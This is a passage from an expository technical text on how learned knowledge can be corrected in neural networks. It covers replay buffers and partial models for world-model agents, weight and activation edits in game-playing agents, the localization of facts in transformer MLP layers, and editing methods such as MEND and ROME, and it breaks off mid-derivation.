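The third agent's model predicted the state and the reward two steps ahead, given the current state and one action. Such a prediction depends on what the agent does at the second step. By the end of phase 1 the agent almost always headed for T1, so the model had learned where the agent ends up when it heads for T1. Its predictions were accurate for that policy but misleading for any other. Van Seijen and colleagues had found a similar pattern in their own grid world. As they lengthened the prediction from one step to two and then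 five, the agents learned a single task faster, but the LoCA regret rose from about 1,700 to 24,900 and then 34,800. A design that does better on the usual measure, speed on one task, can therefore be much harder to correct.

In phase 2, the second and third agents mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, so they earned less than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting the reduced reward.

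Neural world models have a further problem with their training data. An agent stores past transitions (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and trains its model on random samples from the buffer. Training on old experience protects the network against catastrophic forgetting. But after the reward at T1 has changed, the buffer is still full of records from phase 1, in which the reward at T1 is 4. The model trains on old and new records together, so its prediction ends up between the old and new rewards. In a later experiment with DreamerV2, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of phase 2, when the true reward was 1. Because the reward at T2 is only 2, planning with this model still favors T1.

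Deleting the old records causes the opposite failure. When Wan and colleagues emptied DreamerV2's buffer at the start of phase 2 and refilled it with new episodes, the model learned the correct reward for T1. But all the new records came from the zone around T1, and the model's predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. The agent had learned that T1 was poor but had lost the information that T2 was better. A small buffer has the same effect more gradually, as new records replace the old ones.

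So a large buffer preserves the error, and a small one loses knowledge that was still correct. Wan and colleagues found no buffer size that avoided both problems in a neural version of Dyna, a classic design in which the agent also trains its value function on its model's predictions. They did get a linear version of Dyna to adapt. It represented each state as a long list of zeros with a few ones, so correcting one state changed only weights shared with a few similar states. It could adapt because it lacked most of the sharing that makes a neural network useful for images.

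### Two repairs

The old records are harmful only near T1. An ordinary full buffer deletes its oldest record whenever a new one arrives. The buffer in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) instead deletes the oldest record in the new one's neighborhood, once that neighborhood has reached a set limit. New observations at T1 therefore replace old ones there, and the records about T2 remain.

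The program must identify which states are neighbors. The researchers first let the agent act at random, then trained a network to give each state a vector. The training pulls the vectors of two states together if one action leads from the first to the second, and pushes the vectors of other states apart. Two states count as neighbors if the distance between their vectors is below a threshold. After this early stage, the network stays fixed.

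With the new buffer, the neural version of Dyna adapted in both Mountain Car and a small grid world with image input. In Mountain Car it needed only about 30,000 records, whereas the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. In the grid world, agents with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best result for a while in phase 2, when their buffers held enough new records to outweigh the stale ones and still held useful old records from everywhere else. The agents then got worse as those useful old records disappeared.

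PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, so deleting single records would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues instead kept the sequences and erased only the outdated rewards in them. Both programs then adapted in Reacher, and DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 for T1. DreamerV2 also adapted in a version of Reacher where the targets moved between episodes.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only rewards, and only in environments that an agent can explore by acting at random. If a path closes or a new one opens, the distances between states change, and a fixed network would misjudge which records to delete. The task was also short, at about 25 actions for the arm to reach a target. Longer tasks demand more of planning, which a better buffer does not improve.

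Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided up the model as well as the data. In the simplest version, the agent groups states by the rewards they give and keeps a separate network and buffer for each group. In a less resource-intensive version, the groups share one network, but each has its own output part for predicting rewards. When a classifier detects a reward that doesn't fit earlier experience, the agent discards the affected group's stale records, freezes the rest of the model and retrains that group's output part.

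Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer all adapted much faster with partial models than with local forgetting. The version with separate networks took three times the memory and running time of an ordinary agent, while the other version took about as much as an ordinary agent. Alver and colleagues also made the test harder by adding random noise to the rewards and, in one variant, making the zone around T1 slippery in phase 2, and they report similar results. In the slippery variant, though, an agent that retrains only a reward output probably does well without learning about the new surface, since the best route from most places avoids the zone.

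Partial models store the fact almost separately, like a row in a database table. In every run the agents divided the environment into T1, T2 and everything else, which isolates exactly the fact that the test changes. This division is easy to find when an environment has two rewards of different sizes, but it would be much less obvious in a world with thousands of overlapping facts. Alver and colleagues also assume that the agent explores well at the start and has a good measure of how similar two states are. The experiments in this line of work, from 2020 to 2024, use small simulated tasks, so they show that neural world models can adapt to a local change but not how well the repairs scale.

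### Changing weights in a game-playing agent

In all of these tests, the agent corrects itself from new experience. Other researchers have tried to change a trained policy by modifying its network directly, which requires finding which part to modify.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, did this by editing weights. They trained a model-free agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin. The agent's network had five convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small pattern detectors across an image) and no memory of earlier frames. For a given frame, the researchers calculated how much each part of the third layer contributed to the value function, and grouped the results into features that responded to particular kinds of object. These features helped explain some of the agent's errors.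 For example, its estimated chance of success once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single frame because a yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature.

They then changed weights by hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws and, in a separate edit, to enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and counted the percentage of levels that it failed for each reason:

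| Version of the agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first edit raised collisions with buzzsaws more than thirtyfold and did not increase any other kind of failure. The second edit also raised collisions with enemies moving right, from 0.12 to 0.97 percent. The researchers point out that enemies can change direction, which may account for this.

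But neither edit was complete. The edit made the agent only about 40 percent blind to buzzsaws, measured against the failure rate of an agent that really cannot see them (last row of the table). Repeating the procedure brought this to around 50 percent, and the researchers could not go further without harming other abilities. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the feature they found. Disabling one copy of a piece of knowledge may therefore leave others working.

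The success also depended on how the agent had trained. CoinRun generates new levels at random, so an agent has to learn to recognize objects. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 fixed levels, its features were much harder to interpret, and it seemed to have memorized how long each level lasts. Such an agent would have had few recognizable features to edit.

Blinding an agent to buzzsaws is also a limited correction, because it weakens the agent's detection of them without changing any stored statement that they are deadly. In CoinRun, the agent would behave much the same after either change. The behavior would differ if the agent had to use buzzsaws for something else, such as cutting wood.

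### Changing activations in a maze and a puzzle

Changing activations is easier to try out and to undo, because it leaves the weights unchanged. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a model-free agent that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. Nobody could have told from the rewards alone which one it was learning to pursue, because both had always led to the same place.

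The network has 3.5 million weights. About halfway through, it produces 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found eleven in which the high values followed the position of the cheese. To check whether these channels influenced the agent's choices, they replaced the activations in all eleven with those from another maze. The agent's preferred action at the point where the two routes part changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

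Next, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one channel to a high value, as if the cheese were at the corresponding place. The agent often went there and ignored the real cheese, but places far from its usual route to the top right corner were harder to target. In small mazes without cheese, the agent took each step toward the target with an average probability of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels raised this only to 0.695, and putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. They infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not identified, which matches the experience with buzzsaws.

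They also tried adding and subtracting whole patterns of activation. To get a "cheese vector", they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference in activations. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. So one can't assume that adding such a vector will strengthen a goal or that subtracting it will weaken the goal.

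Adding the same vector to a network's activations at every step is mathematically equivalent to changing a bias, one of the fixed offsets the network learns along with its other weights. So if one vector suits every situation, an edit to activations can become a permanent edit to weights. The cheese vector depends on the maze and the cheese's position, although Mini and colleagues found that a vector from one maze could work in another.

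The agents in CoinRun and the maze react to what they see. But in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans inside an agent that has no explicit model of its environment. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle on an 8 × 8 board where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries activations over from one move to the next.

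For each square of the board, a layer holds 32 activations. Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from these 32 numbers what would happen on that square later in the game. One probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square again, and from which direction. The other predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes often grew forward from a box and backward from a target at once, and they changed when the first attempt led to a dead end. The routes also became more accurate if the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before it began.

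A probe has one vector for each possible answer, and it scores an answer by the dot product of that vector with the activations. To change the plan, Bush and colleagues added the vector for the answer they wanted:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of 32 activations for a square, and w is the probe's vector for an answer such as "never" or "down". The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. In levels that tested the agent's own path, the agent solved the level by the long route 90 to 99 percent of the time, depending on which layer they changed. In levels that tested the path of a box, the rate was 56 to 81 percent. With random vectors of similar size, it was 4 to 34 percent.

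"Model-free" therefore describes how engineers design an agent, and training may still produce something inside it that performs some functions of a world model. This makes such an agent easier to read and steer than the corridor example suggests, but it does not make the facts behind its plans easier to edit. The researchers had to add the "never" vectors again at every move. The weights stayed the same, so the agent would take the short route the next time they left the vectors out. They also changed a conclusion rather than a fact, much like the 0.656 in the corridor, because the agent planned not to use the short route although nothing on the board blocked it. Putting a wall there would be a simpler way to make the agent treat the route as blocked, since it sees the whole board, and Bush and colleagues give examples of its plans adapting as walls appear and disappear. That works for facts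 the agent can observe, but the rule that boxes cannot be pulled never appears on the board. The agent could learn it only through training, so any trace of it that outlasts a game is in the weights.

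## Can the weights that hold a given fact be found?

Editing a fact stored only in the weights requires knowing which weights to change. Those weights are harder to identify when many facts share them, but it may still be possible. A fact might depend slightly on all of a model's billions of weights, or mostly on those in one stretch of layers, which would make it much easier to edit. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups reported evidence that facts are concentrated in one stretch of layers, specifically in the MLP layers. Later experiments supported parts of their account but showed that it poorly predicts where an edit will work.

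### The MLP layer as a memory

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an account of what those weights do. Leaving out the offsets, the output of an MLP layer is a sum with one term for each of its neurons:

MLP(z) = σ(k₁ · z) v₁ + σ(k₂ · z) v₂ + …

Here kᵢ is a row of the first matrix, W_fc, and vᵢ is the matching column of the second, W_proj. Each neuron compares its key kᵢ with the incoming vector z. The better the match, the more of its value vᵢ it adds to the residual stream. (A key here is a row of weights, not the vector entering a matrix as in the earlier two-key example.) The formula is another way of writing the MLP, so it doesn't show whether the keys and values correspond to anything recognizable.

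Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 neurons, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. For example, a neuron in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. In general, the lower layers responded to wording and the upper layers more to topics.

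The values were harder to interpret. The researchers used the model's output matrix to turn each value into a ranking of possible next words. For up to 3.5 percent of neurons in the top layers, the highest-ranked word was the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. That share is small, but well above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. In the first ten layers, it was close to zero.

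This memory also works very differently from a database lookup, because an answer usually comes from a blend of hundreds of values. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the top word for the layer as a whole was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

Researchers still use the key-value interpretation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations into recognizable parts, and reports that the neurons are nearly as interpretable.

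### Four neurons for a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went further and looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They worked with the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and gave it sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each neuron they calculated a score:

score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(t · a) dt

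In this formula, a is the neuron's normal activation on the sentence, and P′ is the rate at which the probability of "Dublin" changes as the activation changes. In effect, the researchers turned the neuron up from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and added up the effect on that probability. They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one, and then only those that most paraphrases of the sentence had in common. Comparing paraphrases should remove neurons that respond to a particular wording.

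About four "knowledge neurons" per fact remained, partly because the researchers adjusted the paraphrase threshold until the average for each relation lay between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative than this count. Two facts with the same relation, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

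Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. So the neurons contribute to the fact, but most of the probability remains without them. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by subtracting the vector for the old answer from the neurons' values and adding a multiple of the vector for the new one. The new answer became the most probable in 34.4 percent of cases, and in none when the neurons were chosen at random.

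### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed a different test, called causal tracing, before they made the Eiffel Tower edit. It works on activations and requires running the model several times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record every activation.
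2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one chosen token and layer they overwrite the vector with the one from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The effect of the chosen vector is the probability that it brings back:

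effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of where information about the answer is present.

Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, completed correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent with noise. The map showed strong effects at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first was expected, because the model's prediction is computed from there. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of what the noise had removed.

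The researchers also restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When they restored the vector at a low layer but kept the MLP outputs above it corrupted, the recovery disappeared. This indicates that the middle MLP layers have to process the subject before the model can recall the fact.

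Causal tracing is less precise than the single-vector result suggests. Restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect, so the 6.6-point figure comes from restoring ten neighboring layers at once, which in GPT-2 XL contain roughly 200 million weights. The location also varies between facts. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the important token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. Still, the average pattern was similar in models with 334 million to 20 billion weights.

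Meng and colleagues inferred from these results that a middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds facts about that subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Recall in three stages

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the early MLP layers first add many of the tower's attributes to the vector at "Tower", regardless of which one the sentence needs. Information about the relation, here location in a city, then moves to the last token. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Paris", from the vector at "Tower".

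On this account, the fact depends on the MLP weights that add "Paris" to the tower's vector, the attention weights that extract it, and whatever recognizes the relation. An editor could in principle intervene at any of these stages. The attention weights presumably serve many other landmarks too, so changing them to edit one tower's location would risk altering the locations of others. This is a reason to prefer the MLP layers, but it does not identify the best layer for a particular fact.

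### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing GPT-2 XL at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the strong effects. But they compared averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, each fact should be easiest to change near the layer where its own trace is strongest.

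Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. GPT-J has 28 layers, and the usual editing methods change some of layers 4 to 9. Many facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues edited every fact at nine different layers with ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, which makes one small calculated change to the second matrix of an MLP layer. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

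score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, for example, scores 0.875.

They then fitted regressions to predict the score. One used only the choice of layer, one used only the tracing effect at the edited layer, and one used both:

score ≈ a(layer) + b(layer) · tracing effect

Each layer has its own baseline a and slope b. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the regression accounts for. If tracing helped to choose a layer for each fact, adding tracing results to the regression should raise R² noticeably.

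| Edit and measure of success | R², layer only | R², tracing only | R², both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer with ROME | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| The same, for the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces | 0.927 | 0.020 | 0.929 |
| The same, scored on paraphrases, all facts | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Erasing the old answer with ROME | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Forcing the true answer despite noise, by fine-tuning five layers | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

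Adding the tracing results improved the fit by 0.001. Facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit at layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, where the correlation between trace strength and editing success was −0.13. The correlation was near zero at most other layers.

The first row could mislead on its own, because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer except the last. Most of the variation probably reflects the failure of edits at layer 28, which left little for tracing to explain. The row for paraphrases is a better test, because success varied more and the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, but tracing still added only 0.024.

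Hase and colleagues also made the editing task more like tracing, to give tracing a better chance. They tried erasing facts instead of overwriting them, since knowing where a fact is might help more with erasure, but the result was the same. The largest gain in edit scores, 0.032, came from a task of no practical use, in which the edited model had to give the true answer with noise added to the subject, as in causal tracing. Results were similar with other editing methods, another dataset, GPT-2 XL, and a different way of locating facts, which sets activations to zero.

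### Why the two questions come apart

Causal tracing changes activations to find where information about the answer is present while the model runs. An edit changes weights, and it succeeds if the output changes, wherever the information was before. An edit can succeed at a layer other than the one tracing identifies because all layers add to the same residual stream. For example, a change to layer 6 can add enough "Rome" to outweigh the "Paris" that layers 15 to 20 add. It can also change the input to those later layers, and therefore what they add. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so.

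This is close to the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it extends to layers well outside the middle. It is not obvious how this can be true, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite a study of BERT to support the claim that the order of layers can change with little effect on behavior, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study to support the claim that arbitrary swaps do serious damage.

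Causal tracing helped by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where edits work better on average than at other tokens. But it does not help researchers choose which layer to edit for a particular fact, at least in the two models tested, both of which have at most 6 billion weights.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the changed weights held the old fact. Wang and Veitch (2025) make a similar point in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They optimized changes to the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, and found that randomly chosen heads worked about as well as heads picked by a localization method. Being able to edit in many places is convenient for correcting an answer, but it can be a problem for removing dangerous knowledge, because an edit in one layer may override a fact stored in another without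 changing the weights that hold it.

### Do these neurons hold knowledge?

A further weakness in the evidence for knowledge neurons is that the same search gives similar results for grammar. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that make BERT choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. They found one neuron for each case, in the same upper layers as the knowledge neurons, and the measures of localization were in the same range as for facts.

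Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "these", "both" and "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which is not a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together and does not encode the grammatical rule. Silencing neurons changed at most 5.2 percent of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons produced the new answer in only 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

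On grammatical sentences, causal tracing no longer showed the division between MLP layers at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt, and many of the factual traces lacked it too. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in what words follow others, and that these do not amount to knowledge.

Their experiments show that these methods also locate things other than facts, and that a few neurons alone rarely determine an answer. The stronger conclusion depends on what counts as knowledge. One of their reasons for it is that a model edited to make Rome the capital of Canada still completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Meng and colleagues had already noted that the ROME editing method changes an association in only one direction. A one-way association may be too limited to count as knowing which city is the capital, yet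 still be stored in the weights, where an editor can change it.

Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?* that for many facts, a search finds different neurons depending on how the question is worded. For those facts, someone who edits the neurons found with one wording could miss those found with another.

### Splitting up the weights themselves

All of these methods search among the network's neurons and layers. These may be the wrong units, both because of superposition and because one piece of computation can extend over several layers. Since 2025, some researchers have tried to divide up the weights in other ways.

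Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector θ and write it as a sum:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C

Each component can contain weights from any layer. The components are trained toward three goals: they should add up to the original network, the network should need only a few of them for each input, and each should be as simple as possible. Ideally, one component would contain everything the network uses for one task, including weights that other components also use. The method approximately recovered the correct components in toy networks where researchers already knew them, including one network with features in superposition.

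The method took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) changed it in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each matrix into pieces that are each the product of one column and one row, and train a small function to estimate which pieces matter for a given input. During training they randomly weaken the pieces that the function rates as unimportant, and penalize any change in the network's output. This worked on somewhat larger networks, though still toy ones. If the approach worked on a full language model, an editor could look for the component behind a fact and change only that, but neither paper attempts such an edit.

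*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) studies real language models with up to about 7 billion weights. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. Directions the model uses for many kinds of text have high average curvature over the training data, while a direction that matters only for one memorized passage has high curvature for that passage but low average curvature. The researchers therefore ranked directions in the weight matrices by average curvature and removed the lowest-ranked ones.

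The edited models reproduced far fewer memorized passages, and their logical reasoning remained largely intact. They also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, although they could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the answer. This suggests that factual recall relies on more specialized directions in the weights than reasoning does, which is encouraging for editing facts without damaging other abilities. However, the method removes these directions in bulk. It separates directions that matter for rare, specific material from those in general use, but it cannot identify the ones for a particular subject, such as the Eiffel Tower.

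## How do editing methods rewrite the weights?

Changing a model's answer doesn't require knowing exactly which weights hold the old one. Most methods add a computed change to one or a few weight matrices, usually in the MLP layers. For a single fact, this change is typically a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The row determines which inputs trigger the change and how strongly, and the column determines what the change adds to the matrix's output. In the earlier example with the weights (2, 1), gradient descent used the key k1 as the row, so the change also affected the output for k2, which overlaps with k1. Editing methods differ largely in how they choose a better row.

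### Fine-tuning on the new fact

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the new fact until it gives the new answer. Meng and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL with the false facts in CounterFact, changing only one layer and stopping the training early. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Every edit succeeded on the original prompt, and 87.9 percent succeeded on paraphrases of it. But the edits also affected neighboring subjects, for which the old answer should have stayed more probable. It was more probable in only 40.4 percent of those cases, down from 78.1 percent before the edits.

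Zhu and colleagues, who had seen unlimited fine-tuning wipe out other facts, proposed a limit on how far each weight may move:

minimize L_new(w) subject to |wᵢ − wᵢ⁰| ≤ ε for every weight i

Here L_new is the loss on the new facts, wᵢ⁰ is the original value of a weight, and ε is the limit. When Meng and colleagues added such a limit, locality rose to 70.3 percent, but the model had mostly learned to complete one particular sentence and gave the new answer for only 48.7 percent of paraphrases.

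The two-key example shows why limiting weight changes is crude. If no entry of the row (2, 1) may change by more than 2, gradient descent stops at (4, 1). The output for k1 then rises by 2 instead of 3, and the output for k2 rises by 1.2 instead of 1.8. The limit reduces the intended change and the unwanted one by the same factor because it doesn't alter the direction of the weight change.

### Training a second network to make the edits

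Another approach is to learn from many examples what a good edit looks like. In 2021, De Cao, Aziz and Titov introduced KnowledgeEditor, a hypernetwork (a network whose output changes the weights of another network). According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), KnowledgeEditor takes the new fact as input and produces a mask that rescales the entries of the fine-tuning gradient.

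In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced MEND, a method that trains small networks to turn the gradient directly into a better weight change. The main obstacle was the gradient's size. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries, and so does its gradient. Even a simple linear network that took all these entries as input and produced one column and one row, 20,000 numbers in total, would need 2 trillion weights.

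The gradient for one example contains far less information than its size suggests. Suppose a matrix W turns an input u into an output y = Wu. The entry in row i and column j affects only the i-th output, and its effect is proportional to the j-th input. So

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ uⱼ, with δᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ

or, for the whole matrix,

gradient = δuᵀ

Every row of the gradient is a multiple of u, so the gradient is a rank-one matrix. The 20,000 numbers in δ and u determine all 100 million of its entries. A text with several tokens produces one product of δ and u per token, and the full gradient is the sum of these products. MEND processes each product separately and adds up the results.

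For each product, MEND's networks read u and δ and output replacements, ũ and δ̃. The edited matrix is

W_new = W − α δ̃ũᵀ

where α is a learned step size. Before training, the networks return their inputs unchanged, so MEND starts out from ordinary fine-tuning and learns to improve on it. This starting point matters a great deal. Without it, the success rate on a small version of GPT-2 fell from 86 to 27 percent.

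Each training example contains an edit, a rephrased version x′ with its answer y′, and an unrelated input x. MEND makes the edit, and training then adjusts its networks to lower this loss:

0.1 · [−log p_new(y′ | x′)] + KL(p_old(· | x) ‖ p_new(· | x))

The first term falls when the edited model answers the rephrased question correctly. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the edit leaves the predictions for the unrelated input unchanged. Generalization and locality are therefore explicit goals of the training.

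On T5-XXL, a question-answering model with 11 billion weights, MEND succeeded 89 percent of the time, averaged over edited and rephrased questions. Plain fine-tuning came close, at 87 percent. KnowledgeEditor succeeded only 4 percent of the time, although it had reached 95 percent on the much smaller BERT. On GPT-J, MEND scored 88 percent and fine-tuning 80 percent. The edits there were meant to make GPT-J continue a Wikipedia passage with ten tokens written by a smaller model, so they tested control over the model's text more than knowledge of facts.

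Some edits also spread too far. After Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to correct a small T5 model's answer about the president of Mexico, the model named the same man, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, as the vice president. MEND handles several edits by computing the changes separately and adding them up, and with 125 edits at once in a small model, its success rate dropped from 98 to 67 percent. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* reports that MEND also becomes less effective, and eventually stops working, as the weights move away from their original state, because it learns to edit the model in that state. The survey also describes a successor, MALMEN, that can edit thousands of facts at once.

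### ROME: solving for the change

Meng and colleagues calculated the change instead of learning it. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second MLP matrix, W_proj, as a memory that maps keys to values. As in the two-key example, a key is the vector that enters the matrix. To edit a fact, ROME finds the subject's key, chooses a new value for it, and changes the matrix so that the key produces that value.

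To find the key for the Eiffel Tower, an editor runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the tower's name, and records the vector that enters W_proj at the last token, "Tower". The average of these vectors is k*. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name.

The new value, v*, has to make the model answer "Rome". The editor replaces the MLP's output at "Tower" with an adjustable vector z and uses gradient descent to find the z that minimizes

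−log P(Rome | location prompt, z) + KL(predictions with z ‖ original predictions)

The weights stay fixed during this search. The first term makes "Rome" more probable after prompts about the tower's location. The second term keeps predictions for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the tower as a tower.

The second term is there because the vector at "Tower" cannot depend on the words after it. The edited layer therefore outputs v* even in sentences about the tower's height or designer, in place of what it used to contribute to those facts.

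The remaining step is to change the matrix. Let the columns of K be the keys already stored in the matrix W, and let the columns of V be their values. The new matrix Ŵ should disturb the old pairs as little as possible while producing v* exactly:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The derivation assumes that W is the best fit to the old pairs. The derivative of the squared error is then zero at W, which gives

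W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

This assumption costs nothing if V simply means the outputs that W produces now, since the error is then zero. The standard way to add the constraint is with Lagrange multipliers, here a vector Λ with one entry for each output of the matrix. Setting the derivative to zero again gives

Ŵ KKᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves

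(Ŵ − W) C = Λk*ᵀ

C is symmetric, so multiplying by its inverse gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Only Λ is still unknown. Inserting the update into the constraint Ŵk* = v* gives

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The result is again a column times a row. The column is a multiple of v* − Wk*, the difference between the desired output and the current one. ROME uses C⁻¹k* as the row, whereas gradient descent would have used the key k*.

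### What C estimates

C is the sum of kkᵀ over all the stored keys, but nobody has a list of the keys stored in a language model. Meng and colleagues instead ran the model on a sample of Wikipedia text and averaged kkᵀ over the vectors that entered the matrix. An average works as well as a sum because multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the update.

C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. Multiplying k* by C⁻¹ shrinks its components in the heavily used directions, so most of the change goes into directions that other text seldom uses. But C contains no facts, and a subject that rarely appears in the sample gets little protection unless its key resembles common ones.

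In the two-key example, the stored keys are k1 = (1, 0) and k2 = (0.6, 0.8), and the editor wants to raise the output for k1 by 3. C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and

C⁻¹k1 = (1, −0.75)

The dot product of this vector with k1 is 1, so Λ is 3 and the update is

3 · (1, −0.75) = (3, −2.25)

This is the change from the earlier example that leaves the output for k2 as it was.

Now suppose the row also stores a value for a third key, (0.8, 0.6). C then has the rows (2, 0.96) and (0.96, 1), and the formula gives the update

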